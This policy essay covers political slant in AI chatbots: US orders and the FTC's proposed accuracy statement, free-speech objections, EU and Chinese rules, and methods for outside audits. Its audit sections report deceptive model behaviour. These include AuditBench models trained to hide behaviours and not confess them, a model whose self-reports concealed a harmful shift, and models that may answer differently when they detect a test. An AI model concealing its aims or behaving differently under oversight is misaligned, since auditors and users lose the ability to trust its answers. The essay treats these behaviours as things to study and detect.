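The president's budget office turned the order into purchasing rules on December 11, 2025, in memo M-26-04. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts for language models. They must also get basic documents from the vendor, such as a summary of how the model works and its rules for acceptable use, along with a way for staff to report answers that break the principles. The memo relies on this paperwork rather than requiring a minimum score on a test of slant.

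The three groups concede that the order may well be lawful for the government's own purchases, because a government can generally choose which speech to pay for. But a developer usually sells the same model to everyone, so changing it for all users may be cheaper than keeping a separate version for officials.

The order also lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as objectionable ideas, all of which are associated with the left. Its defenders could reply that the problem is on the left because most models lean that way. Even so, a developer that wants government contracts can see from the list which answers are likely to cause trouble, and it has less reason to worry about a tilt to the right.

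### The order against state laws

On the day the memo came out, Trump signed a second order, number 14365, which concerned the states. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and an attempt to put the ban into a defence bill had also failed. Kevin Moriarty, a lawyer who once advised a Democratic chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes the order as another attempt at the same goal (Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*).

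The order created a group in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the communications regulator to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models".

The order's main target was a Colorado law meant to stop AI from discriminating when companies use it to decide who gets a job or a loan. According to the order, such a law could force models to produce false results.

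### The Commission's argument

The FTC published its proposed statement on July 1, 2026, almost four months late. The vote was 2–0 (FTC, 2026). Moriarty points out that the Commission no longer has any members from the opposing party, who might have criticised the proposal or vouched for it.

The argument has five steps:

1. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deception, meaning a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them.
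2. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to do what the user wants as accurately as the technology allows.
3. Consumers rely on this. They accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time, according to a figure in the statement that Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports.
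4. A company that deliberately steers answers toward a different aim, without adequately disclosing it, is therefore likely to deceive them.
5. Obeying a state law is no defence, and federal law may override a state law that requires such steering.

The FTC's proposed policy statement gives the example of a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. It also covers companies that change answers because of political or public pressure, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). Ordinary mistakes do not count as steering, although a company could still get into trouble for lying about how often its model makes them. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* explains that the FTC also accepts that models balance accuracy against other aims,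 such as brevity, and that people sometimes ask for fiction.

This theory covers steering but not most slant. If a model leans left because of the websites in its training text, and nobody at the company intended that, the company has not pursued a hidden aim. The case is harder when a developer's own tests reveal a lean and the developer decides not to correct it.

The theory would fit Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The statement quotes xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers". Advertising Grok this way while secretly instructing it to protect its owner would make a fairly strong deception case, at least if xAI was already using the description at the time. Yet the FTC's examples of ideology come from the left.

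Moriarty notes that the same reasoning would apply to commercial influence. If users reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products in their interest, a developer that secretly favoured its advertisers would deceive them too.

### What a company would have to disclose

A company can avoid liability by telling users what its model is designed to do. It must make clear that it is putting other aims ahead of those users asked for or would expect, according to a summary of the rule reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

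The further an aim departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice of it has to be. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough. Even a prominent notice might fail if later advertising left people believing the model simply gives the best answer it can.

Moriarty concludes that the FTC's legal argument covers what companies claim about their models, but not what the models write. A company could lawfully sell a "woke" chatbot, or a conservative one like Gab's, if it told customers what they were getting.

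The statement does not specify any wording. Arnold & Porter doubts whether a company could satisfy the FTC by saying that its answers comply with the law, including laws against discrimination. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may also have to describe aims that it did not choose and cannot see.

### The conflict with Colorado

Suppose a bank uses a model to rank loan applications, and the rankings are worse for one racial group. If state law makes the developer liable, the developer may adjust the model to narrow the gap. The FTC objects that the bank expected the most accurate prediction and got something else without being told.

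Colorado had already changed its law when the FTC made this objection. The legislature replaced the original act weeks before it was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Moriarty reads the new version as relying on existing civil rights laws to define discrimination. The FTC says its objection still applies, because a developer could be liable for discriminatory results when customers use its product.

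Even if the FTC is right about that, a developer could obey both laws by adjusting the model and disclosing the change. The Commission would then have to argue that Colorado's law interferes with the federal law's purpose. Moriarty says courts have narrowed this kind of argument, and that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. The statement says only that federal law overrides state law "to the extent it conflicts", and does not name a state law that requires deception.

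xAI sued Colorado over the original act in April 2026, and the Justice Department supported the suit, according to the news service Stateline. The revised law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but enforcement was suspended as of October, reports Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The state's attorney general scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for October 26.

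Colorado's law regulates decisions about jobs, loans and health care, so repealing it would not make any chatbot's political answers more or less slanted.

### Is the proposal final?

The FTC does not appear to have adopted its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Public comments closed on July 31, 2026, and at the end of August the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal, with no later action.

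A final policy statement would not bind anyone by itself. In such a statement, an agency explains how it understands the law, but judges interpret the law for themselves. To enforce its theory, the FTC would have to sue a developer and persuade a court. Until then, the statement would influence companies mainly through their fear of being investigated.

### The free-speech objection

Civil-liberties groups and free-market organisations that usually support lighter regulation raised similar objections to the proposal. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that no "unaltered" model exists for the FTC to restore. A model that has only learned to predict words is not much use, and may ramble without answering the question. Its developer has to teach it how to answer, and somebody has to decide which answers are better.

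They then argue that the First Amendment protects these choices, as it protects a newspaper's. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. Supporters of the law had argued that a few owners controlled the press, much as people now worry about a few owners controlling AI. The Court accepted that this might be a problem but would not let the government fix it by deciding what newspapers printed.

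In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court applied similar reasoning to social media companies that choose which posts to show. It wrote that deciding "the right balance of private expression" is not the government's job. *Moody* concerned companies arranging posts written by people, so the groups are extending it when they apply it to text written by a model. They also rely on users' own right to receive information, which would matter even if a court decided that a model's answers were not the developer's speech.

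The groups ask readers to imagine an agency applying the same policy to newspapers. The agency would announce that newspapers have implicitly promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its coverage or print a prominent warning. Few people would accept that as consumer protection. A later administration with opposing politics could also use the policy to investigate a model for its answers about vaccines or climate change.

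In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the FTC's worry about state laws but opposes the proposal. It says more than 1,800 AI bills are pending across the country and fears that the strictest states will set the rules for everyone. But it wants the FTC to deal with state barriers to commerce without policing the content of algorithms' output. The libertarian Cato Institute objects that the Commission would decide which views are truthful and which are deceptive.

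Requiring disclosure also raises a free-speech problem. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government can require businesses to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial information", such as the terms of a lawyer's fees, but a statement that a company has put ideology ahead of accuracy is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, says making speakers label themselves as partisans is compelled speech.

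Critics also question the FTC's account of what consumers believe. The three groups point out that the statement cites no survey of what people expect from a chatbot. It does quote advertisements, but they promise different things. xAI offers "unfiltered answers", while Anthropic says it trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure". After reviewing the main developers' claims, the International Center for Law & Economics concluded that the FTC may have no workable basis for a case.

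The FTC once rejected a similar argument. In a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, its staff argued that selling a product implies it is reasonably safe. The Commission refused to treat silence alone as deception, because that theory would have almost no limits. Moriarty thinks the argument that AI answers carry an implied promise of neutrality has the same weakness.

### The Commission's best reply

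Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect, and not editorial choices. The Commission has brought such cases before, against Workado over claims about how accurately its software detected AI-written text, and against DoNotPay over a "robot lawyer". In a comment on the proposal, Sayyed (2026) agrees that AI products are not exempt from the ban on deception.

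The reply is convincing when a company has made a specific promise. Suppose a developer advertises that its owner's opinions play no part in its model's answers, but instructs the model in the system prompt to follow them. The FTC could prove deception by comparing the advertisement with the prompt, without deciding which answer about immigration was fair. It could test OpenAI's promise that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers the same way.

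It is much less convincing when the FTC relies on an implied promise of objectivity. To show that a company broke that promise, the Commission has to say what an objective answer would have been, which even researchers with no political stake cannot agree on. A narrow rule against breaking specific promises would probably survive in court, but the broader version in the proposal may not.

Even under a narrow rule, political appointees choose whom to investigate. Ferguson previously opposed sending an FTC complaint about Snapchat's chatbot to the Justice Department, saying it misused Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, but around the same time, three states accused Snap of calling the chatbot safe for children even though it gave them advice about hiding drugs and having sex with adults. Moriarty finds Ferguson's position hard to reconcile with the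 new proposal if the FTC's complaint was similar.

A developer may also adjust its answers before any case is brought. If its lawyers cannot tell which answers might lead to an investigation, the safest course is to please whoever runs the agency. An employee might guess at the government's wishes, just as others guess at the owner's, without a written order. The White House recognised this kind of danger in March 2026, when it proposed that Americans be able to seek redress if federal agencies dictate what AI platforms tell them.

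### Requiring disclosure instead

Governments could also make developers publish how they shape their models and let the public judge the results. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to require this of the largest developers. It says that Americans should know where companies set the "ideological dial", but that the government should not choose the setting.

Under its plan, each developer would publish a "system specification" listing the values it wants the model to have, its policies for different kinds of content, the model's known limitations and the changes from fine-tuning. The developer would also publish its tests, including tests of ideological neutrality. Employees who reported violations would be protected from retaliation and might get a share of any penalty. These provisions for employees could help greatly in exposing steering, because staff are often the only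 people who know that an instruction exists.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also support some disclosure, as long as it is limited to facts. They think a law could probably require companies to disclose system prompts, because the text already exists and a company would not have to describe its own beliefs. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants wanted at least some openness about system prompts.

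| What developers would publish | America First Policy Institute | Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Not listed separately | May be lawful to require | Hidden instructions, if the published text is complete |
| Training data sources | Yes | May be lawful to require | A choice of text that favours one side |
| Intended values | Yes | Doubtful if companies must characterise their own ideology | What the developer was aiming for |
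| Results of neutrality tests | Yes | Not yet, because current tests are too unreliable | How far the model leans on a given test |

The disagreement over test results is partly practical. The groups say benchmarks often fail to measure what they are supposed to. This problem is severe in tests of political slant, since Grok 4.3 came first in one and last in another. If a law let each developer choose its own test, most would probably choose one that made them look neutral.

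The institute expects customers to leave a developer that admits to a political aim, but most users in Zou's survey did not know their chatbot's published rules on training data. Disclosure would more likely work through journalists, competitors and lawyers, who have a reason to read long documents and tell others what they find.

A disclosure law also depends on the documents being true and complete. xAI published Grok's prompts in 2025, but they did not include the sentence it later blamed for the antisemitic posts. The law would make such an omission a violation, though someone would still have to discover it. A published prompt also would not show a preference that comes from the model's weights, which seems to be the source of the preference OpenAI's model showed in Convovo's test.

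### How far European law reaches

The European Union has no law that requires chatbots to be politically neutral. Three provisions of its AI Act, passed in 2024, touch on slant, but none fits a chatbot that quietly favours one party.

The EU's AI Act bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. A regulator would struggle to show that a slightly one-sided answer about taxes causes such harm. The Act also classifies a system as "high-risk" if its maker intends it to influence an election or how people vote. This might cover a campaign's persuasion bot, but a general chatbot has no such stated purpose. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

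The part of the EU's AI Act most relevant to ChatGPT or Gemini requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks, so the Commission could ask what a developer has done to prevent large-scale manipulation of voters. But developers do the assessments themselves, and an ordinary lean to the left or right may not count as manipulation.

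The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from their own design. The rule applies to Google Search and X, where Grok answers users in public. In January 2026, the European Commission began investigating X's deployment of Grok because of sexualised images, not political answers.

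This law is harder to apply to a chatbot with its own app, because the EU wrote it for services that spread users' posts or search the web. ChatGPT can search the web, and OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly users of that function in the EU. But the heaviest duties apply only after the Commission designates a service. The same answer from Grok could therefore fall under these duties on X but not in Grok's own app.

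The European approach gives officials less opportunity to favour a side than the American orders do, because neither European law lists unwelcome ideas. But that also makes the laws vague, so a developer could assess the risk to elections, find it small, and change nothing.

### When the state is the source

China's government openly decides by law what AI models may say. Since August 2023, public AI services there have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that could undermine state power. DeepSeek refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, as one would expect under such a law.

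In September 2025, an American government testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The centre belongs to a rival government, which is a reason for caution, but anyone can check whether the models refuse a question by asking it. Some users can also avoid the refusals, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and the American company Perplexity fine-tuned a copy to answer questions that the original refused.

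DeepSeek's slant appears narrow. Its answers resembled OpenAI's in the *Washington Post*'s test of American political questions. A government that wants to protect its own record has no need to change what a model says about American health insurance, so a test of American questions would miss the steering that matters most to Beijing.

Models made outside China may also protect governments that punish criticism. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It asked each model for political criticism of leaders and institutions in ten places.

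In each of ten places, the Board asked about a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. The authorities in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

It used seven requests, including one for a protest flyer, one for a satirical limerick and three for a yes-or-no opinion. The Board ran every combination five times in March 2026, and 13,524 of a possible 14,000 answers arrived intact. It sent the requests in English from Australia through the API, with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off. A model sorted the answers into refusals and compliance, and matched human reviewers 97% of the time. An evasive answer, such as a limerick with no criticism in it, counted as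 a refusal.

Models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited the Thai law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. Other models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, but then wrote flyers criticising Trump or King Charles.

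The pattern was different for requests for opinions, which the models refused about equally often for both groups of countries. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments and to advise against protesting the restrictive ones. They often gave the danger to protesters as the reason, so this advice does not imply support for those governments.

The Board found the gap in models from five of the six developers it tested, naming all but xAI in its summary, so a Chinese developer's compliance with Chinese law cannot explain the overall result. The Board says it cannot tell what caused the gap. Developers may have restricted the models deliberately, or the models may have learned the pattern from training text written under censorship. Training a model to avoid harm could have the same effect, because a protest flyer can get someone arrested in Cambodia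 but not in Chile. Harm avoidance is a less convincing explanation when the request is for a limerick and comes from Australia.

The design also limits what we can conclude from the numbers. The Board chose the ten places by hand, used few prompts and tested models that their developers have since replaced. It did not test the consumer apps, or requests in Thai or Turkish. But the gap between 14% and 34% is large, and it comes from asking the same questions about different governments. That method is also a good way to look for a state investor's influence.

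The Board wants developers to publish the government demands they receive and how they respond, as some social media companies do. It also wants them to tell users when a law or government pressure has affected an answer. Such a rule would cover demands from Washington as well as from Riyadh or Beijing and would not require anyone to define a neutral answer.

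## What would an outside audit of political slant examine?

An audit is an examination of a developer or its model against a stated standard, by people who do not answer to the developer. An audit of political slant would have seven steps:

1. Choose a standard.
2. Draw questions from real use.
3. Put them to the product people actually use.
4. Compare versions over time.
5. Inspect instructions and training records.
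6. Interview staff.
7. Publish the results.

Anyone with enough time and money can test and compare answers. To read internal records or interview staff, auditors need the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

### Choosing a standard

People disagree about what a neutral answer is, but some useful audit standards do not depend on settling that. Auditors can compare answers about voting rules with official records. They can check whether a developer keeps its own promises, such as OpenAI's promise that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. They can also test whether answers moved left or right between two versions, which requires a consistent way of measuring slant but no agreement about where the centre lies. Such checks are the best reply to the possible criticism that an audit would only replace the developer's politics with the auditor's.

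Auditors still need to define a good answer to a contested question. Hall told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that users' perceptions of slant are a starting point. In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, he proposes a more demanding standard, under which a model should admit uncertainty, give the strongest version of each side when an issue is truly contested, and be decisive when the evidence is overwhelming. Someone would have to decide when the evidence is overwhelming. Hall advises Forum AI, which sells such evaluations. Auditors could score answers by both standards and report whether the choice of standard changes the result.

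### Drawing questions from real use

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) show in *IssueBench* how to build a realistic set of questions. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from real conversations with chatbots and used a model to pick out about 32,000 political ones, from which they took 212 issues. They also collected thousands of requests for help with writing and replaced the subject of each with a blank, keeping the spelling mistakes. A request for a "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a template for a "poeem" about any issue. Combining 3,916 templates with the 212 issues, each in neutral, positive and negative wording, produced 2.49 million prompts.

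The researchers sorted answers on a five-point scale from entirely for to entirely against, and counted refusals separately. Two people who labelled 500 answers disagreed on only 14. When the wording was neutral, GPT-4o mini took the same position in at least half of its answers on 180 of the 212 issues. On 111 of those 180, that position was for or against rather than neutral. Some of this is harmless, since few people want a balanced essay on an issue like domestic violence. The models date from 2024, but auditors could use the same method on current ones, and on requests for information as well as requests for writing.

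Auditors should add questions about issues that affect the developer's business, such as AI regulation, and about governments that have invested in the developer. They should also keep some questions secret so that the developer cannot train its model to pass the audit.

### Testing the product people use

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* reports a test in which researchers sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the app, within seconds of each other. The apps' answers were 3.4 percentage points less accurate on average. To make their API requests more like the app's, the researchers then added system prompts that had circulated publicly. The average gap, counting differences in either direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points.

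The rest of the gap could come from filters, personalisation, or software that sends some questions to a different model. Outsiders cannot test these parts separately. The study measured general ability, social bias and flattery, so the gap for political slant could be larger or smaller.

An audit should use the app on free and paid plans, with web search and memory both on and off, and record the sources of each answer. When Forum AI asked ChatGPT why the United States and Israel had bombed Iran, the answer relied entirely on Al Jazeera.

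### How many answers are enough?

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers favour the left and half the right, and an update raises the right's share to 55%. Auditors want an 80% chance of detecting the shift (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of independent answers they need from each version is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

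Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares before and after the update. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a shift from 50% to 55%,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

For a shift to 51%, the same formula gives about 39,000 answers. That is about 25 times as many, because the shift is one fifth as large and the formula divides by the square of the difference.

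These numbers matter because apps are slow to test. In the study that compared apps with the API, researchers limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, collecting 1,560 answers takes about 31 hours and collecting 39,000 takes more than a month, by which time the developer may have changed the model again.

Auditors learn much more from one answer to each of ten questions than from ten answers to one question, because a chatbot that criticises a wealth tax once will probably do so again. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works out an example in which the chance of a given answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. With *K* answers to each question, the variance of the average score is (1 + 2/*K*)/3 times the variance with one answer to each.

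In that example, asking 156 questions ten times each produces 1,560 answers, but they give only about as much information as 390 independent ones. No amount of repetition would raise that number above 468. Rewording the questions does not remove this limit, because answers to different wordings of the same question are still related. On one real test with groups of related questions, Miller found that the correct margin of error was about three times as large as the one that ignored the grouping.

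Asking both versions the same questions helps. Some questions get left-leaning answers from almost any model, and comparing the versions question by question removes much of that variation. In another of Miller's examples, this reduces the variance by a third. The same reduction here would cut the 1,560 questions to about 1,040.

Auditors should also compare a model version with itself, which Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls a null test. Any difference this test shows is noise, and a difference between versions has to be larger to count as a real change. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, a model can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models.

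An overall average can also hide a change. In an early run, Kaplan found that a model's behaviour had shifted on particular traits while its overall score had stayed the same. An average political score could hide a shift in the same way, since xAI's changes moved Grok to the right on the economy and to the left on some social issues.

### What each level of access can show

| What auditors can see | What it can show | Steering it could catch | What it could miss |
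|---|---|---|---|
| Public answers | Slant, refusals, cited sources and sudden shifts | Filters, favoured websites, and large changes made by any method | Who changed the model, how and why |
| API | The model without the app's instructions and filters | A lean from training or fine-tuning, and filters, by comparison with the app | The app's own instructions and search rules |
| System prompts and change logs | What each instruction said, when it changed and who approved it | Slanted instructions, search rules and filters | A lean in the weights |
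| Training data and grading rules | Which texts the developer chose and which answers it rewarded | Slanted training text and fine-tuning | The motive for a choice that looks defensible |
| Internal messages | What executives asked for and why | An owner's order, whatever method staff used | Spoken orders, and staff who guess what the owner wants |

Auditors can detect a slant from a model's answers alone, but they need records or witnesses to prove that someone steered it. If a developer adjusted the model's internal activity, the prompts and training data would still look normal. Auditors would have to inspect the software that runs the model, or compare its answers with those of an unadjusted copy.

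Auditors also need more than documents. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they should always be able to question the model itself, since its outputs are concrete evidence about the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) agrees that answers are useful but argues that records of training and deployment also help auditors design better tests.

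The records may be poor. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) says that AI developers often treat documentation as optional because they work quickly and on several projects at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading developers, recommends that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason. That would discourage companies from hiding records, but an auditor would still have to work out whether a missing record was hidden or never written.

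Interviews can fill some of the gaps. Auditors could ask the people who write grading rules which political examples they argued about, and ask engineers which people can edit the system prompt without approval. They could also ask what happened the last time the owner complained about an answer. They should interview people separately and protect them from retaliation, because an employee who describes an improper order takes a risk.

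The published report should give the dates, the versions tested, all the questions except the secret ones, and the smallest shift the test could have detected. It should also state what access the auditors had, because a finding of no steering means little if they saw only answers. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions.

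### Searching for a hidden aim

Auditors can also look for aims that nobody has told them about. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by training 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. Some models subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others were sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws, a view that a real developer might want to spread.

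An AI agent then acted as the auditor. It questioned each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. Its best tool raised the success rate to 58% by using a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. This tool worked without access to the model's internal activity, but it needed a way to make the model continue raw text, which consumer apps do not normally offer.

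Tools that read or changed the models' internal activity helped less. On the models that were easiest to examine, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On those most strongly trained against confessing, they made the agent perform slightly worse, partly because it followed false leads. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was only 22%.

Results varied a lot from case to case. For one model biased against AI regulation, conversation alone revealed the bias in 1 of 16 attempts. A tool that breaks the model's internal activity into simpler features raised this to 8, one that describes the activity in words raised it to 14, and one that makes the model begin its answers in various chosen ways raised it to 15.

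A political auditor has an easier task in one respect, because it already knows to look for slant. But the planted behaviours may have been easier to find than a slant that develops gradually during training.

Auditors who can fine-tune a copy of the model have another option. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that worked on all seven AuditBench models it was tried on. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their hidden behaviour in more than half of their answers to relevant prompts, and much more often than an ordinary model did. The result is therefore encouraging for detecting strong hidden aims, but it is little evidence that the method would detect faint ones.

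Kaplan found a case in which a model's internal activity showed a change that its answers did not. He fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them could reason step by step before answering. Even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful, its answers to questions about its own behaviour looked no worse than those of a model trained on good advice. But its internal activity shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, and so did its answers when he switched the reasoning off. If political slant behaves the same way, auditors who tested only a chatbot's slower "thinking" mode could miss a slant in its quick mode's answers.

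### How much assurance could an audit give?

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They designed the levels for safety and security, so the last column of this table extends them to political slant.

| Level | Access and length | Estimated cost | Political steering it might catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | API and some internal information, usually for a few weeks | $300,000 to $600,000 | A clear lean in the version tested |
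| 2. Moderate | Internal documents, samples of training records and staff interviews, over months | $1 million or more | Slanted written rules, or a developer that reports only its best test results |
| 3. High | Full access to models, records and staff, over several years | Several million dollars a year | Most deliberate concealment |
| 4. Very high | Continuous checks, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Deception by a determined developer |

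In January 2026, they judged that auditors could already do level 1 and that level 2 would be possible by mid-year if companies invested in it. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but called both dates uncertain.

As written, the proposal would leave out most political slant. It covers misuse by malicious people, behaviour that developers did not intend, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. An owner's decision to tilt answers about taxes fits none of these categories well. An employee's secret edit to the system prompt might count as a security failure, so auditors could have investigated xAI's "unauthorized modification" of May 2025 as one. Brundage and colleagues accept that people could adopt their approach with a different list of risks.

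The audit levels would transfer fairly well to political slant, because they depend on how far auditors must trust the company. At level 1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them, which is a serious weakness if they suspect its owner. At level 2, they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Auditors would therefore need level 3 or 4 to check for secret steering by an owner.

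Some of the most expensive parts of those levels, however, would do little against slant. For example, tracking a company's computing power is meant to find secret training runs, but it wouldn't detect a sentence added to a system prompt, which takes almost no computing power. A political audit could concentrate on prompts, search rules and grading rules, so it might cost less.

### Changes after the audit

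A developer could change a model soon after it passes an audit. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* gives an example of how much an unannounced change can matter. In August 2025, a test of ChatGPT-5 through the API found about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as encouraging delusions, as helpful behaviour. In October, a test under the same model name found roughly the reverse. The comparison used only 14 conversation openings, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the change was very large.

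Auditors should keep testing the model. They could run a fixed set of questions every week, along with some new ones, and investigate when the answers shift. With a 5% false-alarm rate, they should expect two or three false alarms a year even if the model never changes, so when an alarm occurs, they should check the developer's records before accusing anybody.

A signed change log would make those records more trustworthy. Each time staff changed a prompt, filter, search rule or model, the software would record the new version, the time and who approved it. It would add a digital signature and a code calculated from the previous entry, so the codes would no longer match if anyone later deleted or rewrote an entry. The text could stay confidential, with only the codes made public.

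Such a log proves that nobody altered the entries, but not that staff recorded every change. Auditors would also need to make random checks that the logged version matches the one in use. Omitting a change would be much harder if the software that loads the prompts wrote the log automatically than if staff posted copies by hand, as xAI did with Grok's prompts.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the system changes in an important way, but there is no agreed standard for what counts as important. Even a one-sentence edit might be important for political slant, so the rule could depend on the measured change in answers rather than on the size of the edit.

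### Models that behave differently under test

A model may detect that it is being tested and answer more carefully than it would for an ordinary user. A dishonest developer could also identify the auditors' accounts and give them a more balanced version of the model. Kaplan checked whether questions that looked more like tests produced different results and found no sign that they did, but could not rule it out.

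Auditors can make their tests harder to detect by copying the wording and spelling mistakes of real questions, and by asking them through the accounts of consenting users, as the Algorithms+Elections Project did. If the developer cooperates, they could also compare their results with answers that real users received. A large difference would suggest that the chatbot, or the company, was treating the auditors differently. These methods would not catch a model that reliably distinguishes every test from every real conversation, so there is good reason to examine the training records too.

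### Trade secrets and private conversations

Developers have legitimate secrets that an audit could expose. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that even limited technical access can let an evaluator work out a model's size, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. As safeguards, they suggest accounts that expire, records of which files each person opens, and reading rooms on the company's premises. Companies considering a merger already use "clean rooms", where a small team studies confidential documents without passing them on to colleagues who could exploit them.

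These safeguards address most of the objection, especially in audits of slant. Auditors can learn a lot from a system prompt or a rule for grading answers about immigration, and either would help a competitor much less than the model's weights would. The public needs the conclusions and enough evidence to judge them, but not every document.

Users' privacy is harder to protect, because people tell chatbots about their health, families and votes. Auditors can avoid private conversations by using public collections, as Röttger and colleagues did, or by recruiting volunteers. But volunteers may differ from other users, and some claims are about all users' conversations, such as OpenAI's estimate, based on a sample of real use, that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show political bias.

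Auditors could check that estimate without reading most of the conversations by running their own grading software inside OpenAI's systems and taking away only the totals. If they found no bias in 30,000 randomly chosen answers, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.01%. But software that wrongly flagged one answer in a thousand would report about 30 biased answers in the same sample, so people would have to read the flagged conversations, with identifying details removed. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute have tested technology that protects both sides' data in this kind of evaluation, but only on small systems that the public does not use.

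## Who audits AI developers now, and who pays them?

Many people check AI developers, but hardly any of them could catch an owner who was secretly biasing a model's political answers. The evaluators to whom developers give special access mostly study catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The academics and journalists who measure political bias mostly have no more access than the public.

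| Who checks | Who pays | Access | What they may publish | Political slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | The developer | Potentially everything | Usually nothing, since they report to the board | No public example |
| Invited evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Developers or donors | Models, often before release, and some internal information | Findings, after any review the developer requires | Not their subject |
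| Government institutes in the US and UK | Taxpayers | Models before release, if developers agree | What officials and confidentiality agreements allow | Rarely |
| Academics | Universities and grants | Apps, API and open-weight models | Anything | Often |
| Journalists | Their publishers | The same, plus leaked documents | Anything their editors accept | Sometimes |
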